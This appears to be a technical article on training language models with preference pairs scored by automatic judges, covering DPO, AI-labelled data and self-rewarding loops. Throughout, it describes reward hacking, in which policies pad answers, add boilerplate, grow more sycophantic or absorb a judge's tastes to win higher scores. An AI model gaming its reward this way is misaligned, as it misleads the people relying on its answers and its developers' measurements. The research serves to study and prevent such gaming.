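# Training language models on preference pairs scored by an automatic judge, and how the judge's score gets gamed

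## Preference pairs, judges and how a model learns from them

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, when the model already writes fluent text and follows instructions. Its developers now want it to favour good answers over merely plausible ones, so they train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer marked. At first people did the marking. Software can do it too, using a trained scoring model, a second language model, the model being trained, or even a crude rule such as "the longer answer wins". This makes training data cheap, but the software's verdict is only a proxy for quality, and a model can learn to get favourable verdicts without writing better answers.

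Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the model's whole distribution over answers. Answers sampled for the same prompt are called candidates. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of human verdicts on the answers of many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date but also about thirty words longer and much more hedged. A single pair records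 only which answer was preferred, so it doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

### From comparisons to a reward model

People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask labellers to choose the better one in each pair, and train a reward model on the choices. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

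To get from choices to numbers, most work relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $r$ the score. Then the probability that $y_w$ wins is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a win probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means adjusting $r$ until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

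The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, a model can learn only differences from pairs. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt can't safely be compared with a 4 on another. The formula also uses a single scale of quality for all labellers. If half of them like brief answers and half like thorough ones, the fitted model treats their disagreement as noise.

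### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Developers next train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model learned from answers that an earlier model wrote, and it is reliable only for answers resembling those. The further the policy moves from that earlier model, the less its score can be trusted. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for departing from it.

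The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. For each answer sampled from the policy, we divide the policy's probability of giving it by the reference model's and take the natural logarithm. The average over many samples estimates the divergence, in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because the average is over the policy's own answers, it grows quickly when the policy often writes what the reference model would almost never write. It increases comparatively little when the policy stops giving some of the reference model's answers. A policy that dropped half of the reference model's answers, counted by probability, and doubled the probability of the rest would have a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

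The training objective is then reward minus beta times KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the price of one nat of drift in units of reward. A high price holds the policy close to where it started; a low one lets it travel in search of reward. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this penalty the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026. It has a second purpose besides keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, which is to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

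The usual algorithm for this training, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a lot of compute and memory. It samples new answers throughout training. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it also holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

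Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the objective above, namely that its best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In other words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute in practice. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

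$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the win probability, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

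$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The implicit reward is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. The loss is the earlier reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's output.

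The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, as it is for any pair with equal log-ratios. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats (making it about seven times as likely) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3 nats (to about a twentieth of its former probability), the implicit rewards with $\beta = 0.1$ are 0.2 and −0.3. Their gap is 0.5, and since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.6225$, the loss falls to 0.474.

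The same gap also affects the size of the next update on the pair. The update is weighted by $\sigma$ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.38. If the policy had moved the wrong way, with −3 nats for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.62. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

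The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, log-ratios of −1 and −6 also produce a loss of 0.474. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) discuss several reports that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fall during training, and they argue that some fall is to be expected and need not hurt performance. Beta sets how far apart the log-ratios must be to produce a given gap. A gap of 0.5 requires a difference of 5 nats when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 1 nat when $\beta = 0.5$.

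This standard form of the loss uses only one piece of information from the labeller: which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. It does not depend on how much better the labeller judged $y_w$ to be, or on whether the labeller was a person or a program.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but took every harmlessness label from a language model. They sampled two answers to a prompt likely to provoke harmful output, drew one of 16 written principles at random, and asked the labelling model which answer fitted the principle better. They used the probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296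 human ones.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, whereas the earlier labellers had probably favoured them. The labelling model was also overconfident when it reasoned in writing before choosing. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and training improved once the researchers restricted them to between 40 and 60 percent.

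In a cleaner test, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a large language model. They then trained a small policy against each and had people compare the results. Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. The AI-feedback policy did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers rated harmless against 76% for the human-feedback policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Even when the labelling model was no larger than the policy, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68%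 of the time.

Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the starting model, which may have swayed the evaluators. After Lee and colleagues corrected for length, both policies still beat the starting model on the main tasks, but neither kind of feedback brought a meaningful improvement on a further dataset, Stanford Human Preferences.

### What a judge is, and what its score stands for

A judge is anything that scores or compares candidates automatically. One kind, the reward model, takes little compute to run, since it returns a number for each answer, but it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. A language-model judge needs no such training, only a prompt asking it to grade an answer or pick the better of two. The order of the two answers can affect its choice. Lee and colleagues saw this especially in smaller models, so they ran every pair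 in both orders and averaged the results. For grading, they asked for a mark from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each. The policy being trained can also serve as the language-model judge of its own candidates.

A judge can also be a rule. For mathematics it may compare the final answer with a known solution, and for code it may run a set of tests. Flattery and a confident tone don't raise the score, but the rule checks very little of the response. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was reached by sound deduction or guessed and given invented reasoning. They argue more broadly that every judge reduces the many aspects of quality to a simpler signal, and that changing the source of the signal changes what it misses but doesn't make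 it complete. An AI judge, for instance, brings in the blind spots of the model behind it. This argument is more a way of organising the evidence than a finding, but it explains why every type of judge needs scrutiny.

The judge's score is a proxy score, which training raises in place of true quality. To find out what happens to quality meanwhile, experimenters need a second measure that they keep out of training, called the gold score. Human verdicts would be the natural choice, but precise measurements require a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the large one, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large one's score. Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 experiments,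 used GPT-4's verdicts as gold. A gold score of this kind still comes from an imperfect judge, which differs from the proxy only in that the policy never trains on it. Such experiments show how two judges' scores diverge as the policy is optimised against one of them, which is informative, but a person might agree with neither judge.

The divergence between proxy and gold scores is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Over-optimisation means that training or selection has gone so far that the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. Reward hacking means that the policy raises its proxy score through behaviour that does not serve the purpose the score stands for. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Bai and colleagues saw both problems in their over-trained models, which became too harsh or attached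 boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

The formal definitions of reward hacking are stricter than this everyday sense. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies (those that choose actions at random with set probabilities), this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless as a guide. Almost any judge is therefore hackable in principle, though the theorem doesn't show whether a given training run will find the weakness. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking when the true reward ends up lower than the base policy's. In its traffic example, where the true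 reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, a policy is hacking if it makes commutes longer than they are under typical human driving.

For a language model, the natural base policy is the reference model. With that choice, a policy can be over-optimised without reward hacking in the *Correlated Proxies* sense, because a policy trained well past its best point may still write better answers than the reference model did. Reward hacking in the everyday sense can also start before over-optimisation does. For example, a policy may pad its answers from the first steps of training because the judge scores longer answers higher, while its factual accuracy improves enough to keep the gold score rising.

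## Building a dataset of pairs from sampled answers

DPO learns only from the pairs it gets. Much of what decides how a policy turns out therefore happens earlier, when developers turn a list of prompts into a file of chosen and rejected answers. With an automatic judge, one round goes like this:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Sample $N$ candidates for each prompt, from the policy itself or from other models.
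3. Have the judge score every candidate.
4. Mark one candidate as chosen and another as rejected.
5. Drop pairs whose label looks unreliable or whose better answer is still poor.
6. Train the policy on the rest, with a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same method for a family of open Japanese and English models. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from the model they had just fine-tuned. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, graded most answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the developers paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with its lowest. Filtering left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

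### Prompts and candidates

Most developers reuse prompts from the earlier fine-tuning stage, since they already have them. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that prompts the model had not yet seen gave slightly better results than reused ones, and that a mixture of the two did best. Adding new prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Recombining existing answers to expand a dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 left average performance about the same and slightly lowered scores on three benchmarks.

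The next setting is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them. A token that is twice as likely as another at $T = 1$ becomes four times as likely at $T = 0.5$. Near zero, the candidates are almost identical, which leaves little to compare. At high temperatures they differ more, but partly because more of them contain mistakes that the policy would rarely make in normal use. Recent recipes mostly use a temperature between 0.8 and 1.0, with four or five candidates per prompt.

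The candidate answers need not come from the policy. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the most influential early dataset, took all of its answers from a pool of 17 other models, ranging from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Pythia-12B. Four models, picked at random, answered each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each grade. The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would appear on both strong and weak answers and be a less reliable clue to the grade.

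Other developers could use UltraFeedback instead of collecting their own labels, and they kept using it for years. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) lists it among resources "recognized for capturing diverse human judgments", although GPT-4 graded the answers.

The Tülu 3 team updated the same pipeline with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as judge. They averaged each answer's four grades, used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from the answers with lower averages. The final datasets held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the team kept UltraFeedback's prompts but regenerated the answers and labels, the policy trained on the new pairs beat one trained on the original pairs.

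They also added answers from the policy itself. Researchers call such data on-policy, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs sampled from the model in training or from a recent checkpoint of it. The argument for on-policy data is that DPO changes how likely two particular answers are, which may do little to change what the policy writes if it would almost never write either of them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) checked the premise on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting policy it tested tended to give its own answers a higher probability than those of other models. However, a policy's own samples can't include an answer better than the best one it happens to generate.

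In the Tülu 3 team's test, adding on-policy data improved average performance compared with using only other models' answers. But each "on-policy" pair still included an answer from another model, so the test didn't measure the effect of pairs made entirely from the policy's own answers. The main batch of Tülu 3 pairs was mostly off-policy, with 96,911 pairs from other models and 19,444 involving the policy.

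On-policy data also goes out of date, because training moves the policy away from the model that wrote the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a common compromise, which is to generate one batch before training starts and mix it with existing pairs.

### Scoring the candidates

A judge can grade each candidate separately or compare candidates two at a time. Grading four candidates takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. For 20 candidates, grading takes 20 calls and comparing every pair once takes 190. But grades are coarse, and many candidates tie on a five-point scale.

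Cui and colleagues put all four answers into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to grade them together. They also had GPT-4 grade each answer separately, with a single overall score. A reward model trained with the joint grades agreed with human choices 65.2% of the time on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons, against 62.0% for one trained with the separate grades. On three other datasets the two performed about equally well. The joint grades also covered four aspects instead of one overall score, so it's unclear which difference led to the higher agreement on WebGPT.

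Suppose a policy has written four answers to one prompt, and a judge has graded each answer three times on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Candidate | Length in words | Grades | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 150 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 420 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 90 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

C has the highest mean and D the lowest, so under the usual rule C is chosen and D is rejected.

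The three grades for each answer show how much of this is luck. If we draw one grade for C and one for A at random, C's is higher in four of the nine possible combinations, A's is higher in one, and the other four are ties. C's grade is higher than D's in all nine. C's mean grade is 0.33 above A's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.47, so three grades each are too few to tell which answer is better. C's mean is 2.0 above D's, which is more than four standard errors.

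Averaging reduces random error, but slowly, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of grades. If the true gap between C and A were 0.33, each answer would need about 24 grades before the gap was two standard errors above zero. Averaging also can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. Suppose this judge adds half a point to any answer of more than 400 words. All three of C's grades would include the bonus. Without it, C's mean would be 4.17, and A would be the chosen answer.

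Preference training can fail to improve a model when the judge is unstable. *AD4EDU* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions for lecture videos, found no reliable improvement from DPO over the starting fine-tuned model. One possible reason it gives is that the judge's verdicts on the training pairs flipped.

Even a consistent judge often disagrees with people. On 400 comparisons, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, while random guessing among win, tie and loss would have matched 33%. It matched the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with them individually, so its verdicts were about as typical as one person's, at least for these annotators, who were all students.

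The choice among strong judges may matter less than one would expect. The Tülu 3 team had five language models label the same answers to 10,000 prompts and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. That average includes many tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which preference training may hardly affect. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the range was wider, from 18.6 to 21.5.

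### Choosing the two answers

Pairing the best answer with the worst is only one option. Under the Tülu 3 rule, C would be paired with A, B or D with equal probability. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, pairs each of the top two attempts at a task with each of the bottom two. Here that would give C–B, C–D, A–B and A–D. Despite the Tülu 3 result on repeated prompts, this might be sensible for an agent, since each new task and attempt costs much more than a chat prompt.

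The selection rule affects what a model can learn even if the judge never makes a mistake. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns when the chosen answer is the best of $N$ samples. The result is neatest if the rejected answer is a separate random sample. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the sampling model's answers to prompt $x$ that are no better than $y$. If no single answer is very probable, their formula reduces to

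$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The ranking is correct for any $N$, but the gaps are not a fixed property of the answers. Compare an answer at the 90th percentile with one at the median. A reward model trained on best-of-2 pairs would give the better answer a 64% chance of winning. With best-of-4 pairs the chance would be 85%, although the two answers are exactly the same as before.

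A larger $N$ therefore gives clearer comparisons, but it concentrates them at the top of the range (and at the bottom, if the rejected answer is the worst). Answers in the middle are rarely compared with each other. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck. Their analysis covers reward models and a judge that always finds the true best answer, so it doesn't show how DPO would behave with an imperfect judge.

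Developers then filter the selected pairs. Tied scores show no preference, so developers either drop the pair or look for candidates whose scores differ. Many also require a minimum gap. LLM-jp-4's developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points above the worst. For safety pairs, graded from 1 to 5, they required a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits the individual scores instead of the gap, requiring the best of five samples to score at least 4 and the worst at most 3.

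The floor on the best score keeps the policy from learning to prefer a bad answer to a terrible one. The minimum gap removes many labels that a second grading might reverse. Together they skew the data towards prompts of middling difficulty, because a prompt the policy always answers well yields too small a gap, and one it always fails yields no acceptable winner. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes methods that keep pairs with small gaps but weight each pair by its gap, and one that trains on large gaps first and small ones later.

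A pair with a large score gap still may not be useful. C and D would comfortably pass most thresholds, but C is nearly five times as long as D. LLM-jp-4's developers would have excluded this pair, because they dropped any pair whose final answers differed in length by a factor of more than 1.5.

### More samples, worse pairs

If a wide gap is good, sampling more candidates should help, since the best answer gets better and the worst gets worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on four starting models, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. They sampled answers to UltraFeedback's prompts at temperature 0.8 and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares a policy's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline. They relied mostly on the length-controlled win rate,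 which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

Increasing the number of samples per prompt from two to five helped a great deal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 23.75% of comparisons before DPO, 31.86% after training on best-against-worst pairs from two samples, and 45.23% with five. The win rate rose only to 46.88% with 20 samples, then fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. The other models also did not improve steadily as the number of samples grew, although one of the Mistral models gained a little before it declined.

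To find out which answer in the pair was at fault, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 policies. In most cases the best chosen answer was the highest-scoring one or the one at $\mu+2\sigma$, and the best rejected answer was the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ rather than the lowest-scoring one.

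They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, and the length-controlled win rates came out as follows.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42% | – |

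If the scores are roughly normal, the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ is about the ninth-lowest of the 400. Using it as the rejected answer instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate by 7 points when the chosen answer was the highest-scoring, and by 11 when the chosen answer was at $\mu+2\sigma$. The policy learned little from pairs of two good answers. Even the worst pairing produced a win rate above the untrained model's 23.75%.

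Finding a suitable rejected answer doesn't require sampling 400 answers. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the chosen one. With this rule, performance mostly rose as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, though it dropped slightly at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a second reward model, Skywork, performance rose similarly and then levelled off.

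They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it lies on average at about $\mu-1.2\sigma$. The table suggests that the difference hardly matters. With the highest-scoring answer as chosen, rejects at $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ and $\mu$ all gave win rates between 48% and 49.1%, and with 805 questions the standard error can be as large as 1.8 points. The evidence for avoiding rejects from the extreme bottom of the score range is much stronger than the evidence for any exact position above it.

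The benefit of the extra sampling is also modest. With 400 samples, the new rule reached 49.1%, about 4 points more than Xiao and colleagues' own five-sample baseline. Earlier researchers had already reported 48.2% for the same model with five samples and ordinary DPO. Sampling eighty times as many answers therefore gained only about 1 to 4 points, depending on the baseline.

### What an extreme pair teaches

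Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the pairs from 400 samples produced the lowest training loss but a worse policy. In their supporting calculation, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples $n$ as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, until the DPO loss is almost flat and gives little further signal. But the calculation puts the reward model's scores into the loss, and the standard DPO loss doesn't use them.

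 A better explanation begins with what the pair contains. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the effect of a single pair on a simplified policy that reweights the reference model's answers according to a list of features. Let $v$ be the weights on those features and $\delta$ the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer. One training step then changes $v$ by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, v\cdot\delta)\,\delta,$$

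where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Each weight moves in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature, whether or not the feature influenced the grade.

In the example, C and D differ by 2.0 points and 330 words, while A and D differ by 1.67 points and only 90 words. Pairing D with A instead of C would shrink the score gap by a sixth and the length gap by almost three quarters.

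Over a large dataset, accidental differences tend to cancel out. If the chosen answer uses a semicolon in half the pairs and the rejected one in the other half, the policy learns nothing about semicolons. Consistent differences cause problems, and using the worst of 400 answers as the rejected one probably introduces many. That answer may break off halfway, repeat itself or be in the wrong language. The policy rarely makes such mistakes, so it gains little by learning to avoid them. Because they are easy to spot, the loss falls quickly, the updates shrink, and the policy learns little from the pair about the finer differences between a good answer and an ordinary one. This would explain both the low loss and the disappointing win rate, but it is inferred from how the training works, and Xiao and colleagues did not test it.

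Pairs can also pass on differences that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute, more than doubled after DPO. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studied which brands models recommend. Training on Tülu 3's pairs moved the policy's recommendations 8 points closer to those of GPT-4o, the judge, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. Explicit examples can hardly explain such tastes, since across 260,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the chosen answers named the brand in question three times and the rejected answers once.

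One remedy is to build the pair so that the two answers differ mainly in the intended respect. To teach Tülu 3 to follow precise instructions, its developers had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt with one constraint relaxed, then used the answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected answer to the original. These pairs clearly improved the model's score on a test of instruction-following, but special sets of pairs for mathematics and coding did not improve those skills.

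### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Several recent open models are trained on pairs built from their own sampled answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt and using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, because the developers couldn't afford human labels. They ranked the answers by a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning and the length of the text, and required a gap of at least 1.0 between the chosen and rejected answers. They also required the chosen answer to be the longer one, which has the opposite effect to LLM-jp-4's length limit.

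The developers of Index SLM built more than 100,000 pairs in total and used their own reward model for writing tasks. For the chosen answers in safety pairs, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals that the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. The developers adopted the model's refusals. One advantage is that both answers in a pair then share a style, so the refusal itself accounts for more of the difference between them.

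Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs come from other models' answers. Of these, 125,000 are labelled by the size of the model that wrote each answer. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the size-labelled and GPT-judged pairs complemented each other.

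Training on the finished pairs is usually short. Tülu 3 made a single pass through the data. In an earlier test with a length-normalised form of DPO, one pass raised the average benchmark score from the starting model's 55.7 to 57.3, while three passes at the same settings lowered it to 53.4. Olmo 3 also used one pass, and tuned the number of pairs because stopping early mattered. LLM-jp-4 made two passes, but with a stronger KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$, where 0.1 is more common).

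## Repeating the loop with the model as its own judge

On-policy pairs go out of date as the policy trains. In iterative DPO, developers therefore sample new candidates from the updated policy, score them and train again. In self-rewarding training, the updated policy is also the judge, so the judge changes each round too.

### The original experiment

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the usual reward model is limited by human judgment and stays frozen while the policy improves. They wanted a single model that learned both to answer and to judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a small set of seed data. It consisted of 3,200 good human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score. Nobody had written such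 justifications, so the researchers had a model generate them and kept those whose scores ranked the answers as Open Assistant's human raters had. Human preferences therefore entered the training only at the start.

Under the judging prompt, the model awards each answer up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point is for a well-organised, comprehensive answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for an expert, engaging answer with nothing superfluous. None of the five explicitly requires the answer to be true. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with people's ranking of pairs of answers 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% with an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality.

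A fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat wrote new prompts modelled on the seed data. For each prompt, the policy sampled four candidates at temperature 0.7 and graded each one three times, and the grades were averaged. The candidates with the highest and lowest averages became the pair, unless they tied. This produced 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on seed data, so the policy was trained on its own grades only twice. They also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round.

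On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% after the seed data to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. With GPT-4 as the judge on 256 other prompts, the final policy beat the previous one on 47.7%, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. Average answer length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which probably accounts for some of the wins. To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They also preferred the policies to a baseline fine-tuned only on the human-written answers, by a larger margin for each later policy. The sample was small, though, and outside raters would have made the check stronger.

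The model barely improved at mathematics. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, its score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, and its score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the seed prompts, which contained few reasoning tasks, and conclude that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

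They call their results preliminary. They ran the loop in only one setting, and they leave open whether reward hacking can happen within it and under what conditions. They also note that one language model supplied the training reward and a different one did most of the final evaluation, so the two might share a bias.

### The case for the loop and the case against it

One reason to expect self-rewarding to work is that judging is often easier than producing. Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either. The judge doesn't need to be very good. The policy's answers vary in quality, so it can learn from a judge that picks the better of two answers more often than chance. Grading is also a form of instruction following, so training that makes a model better at following instructions might also make it a better judge, which would produce better pairs for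 the next round.

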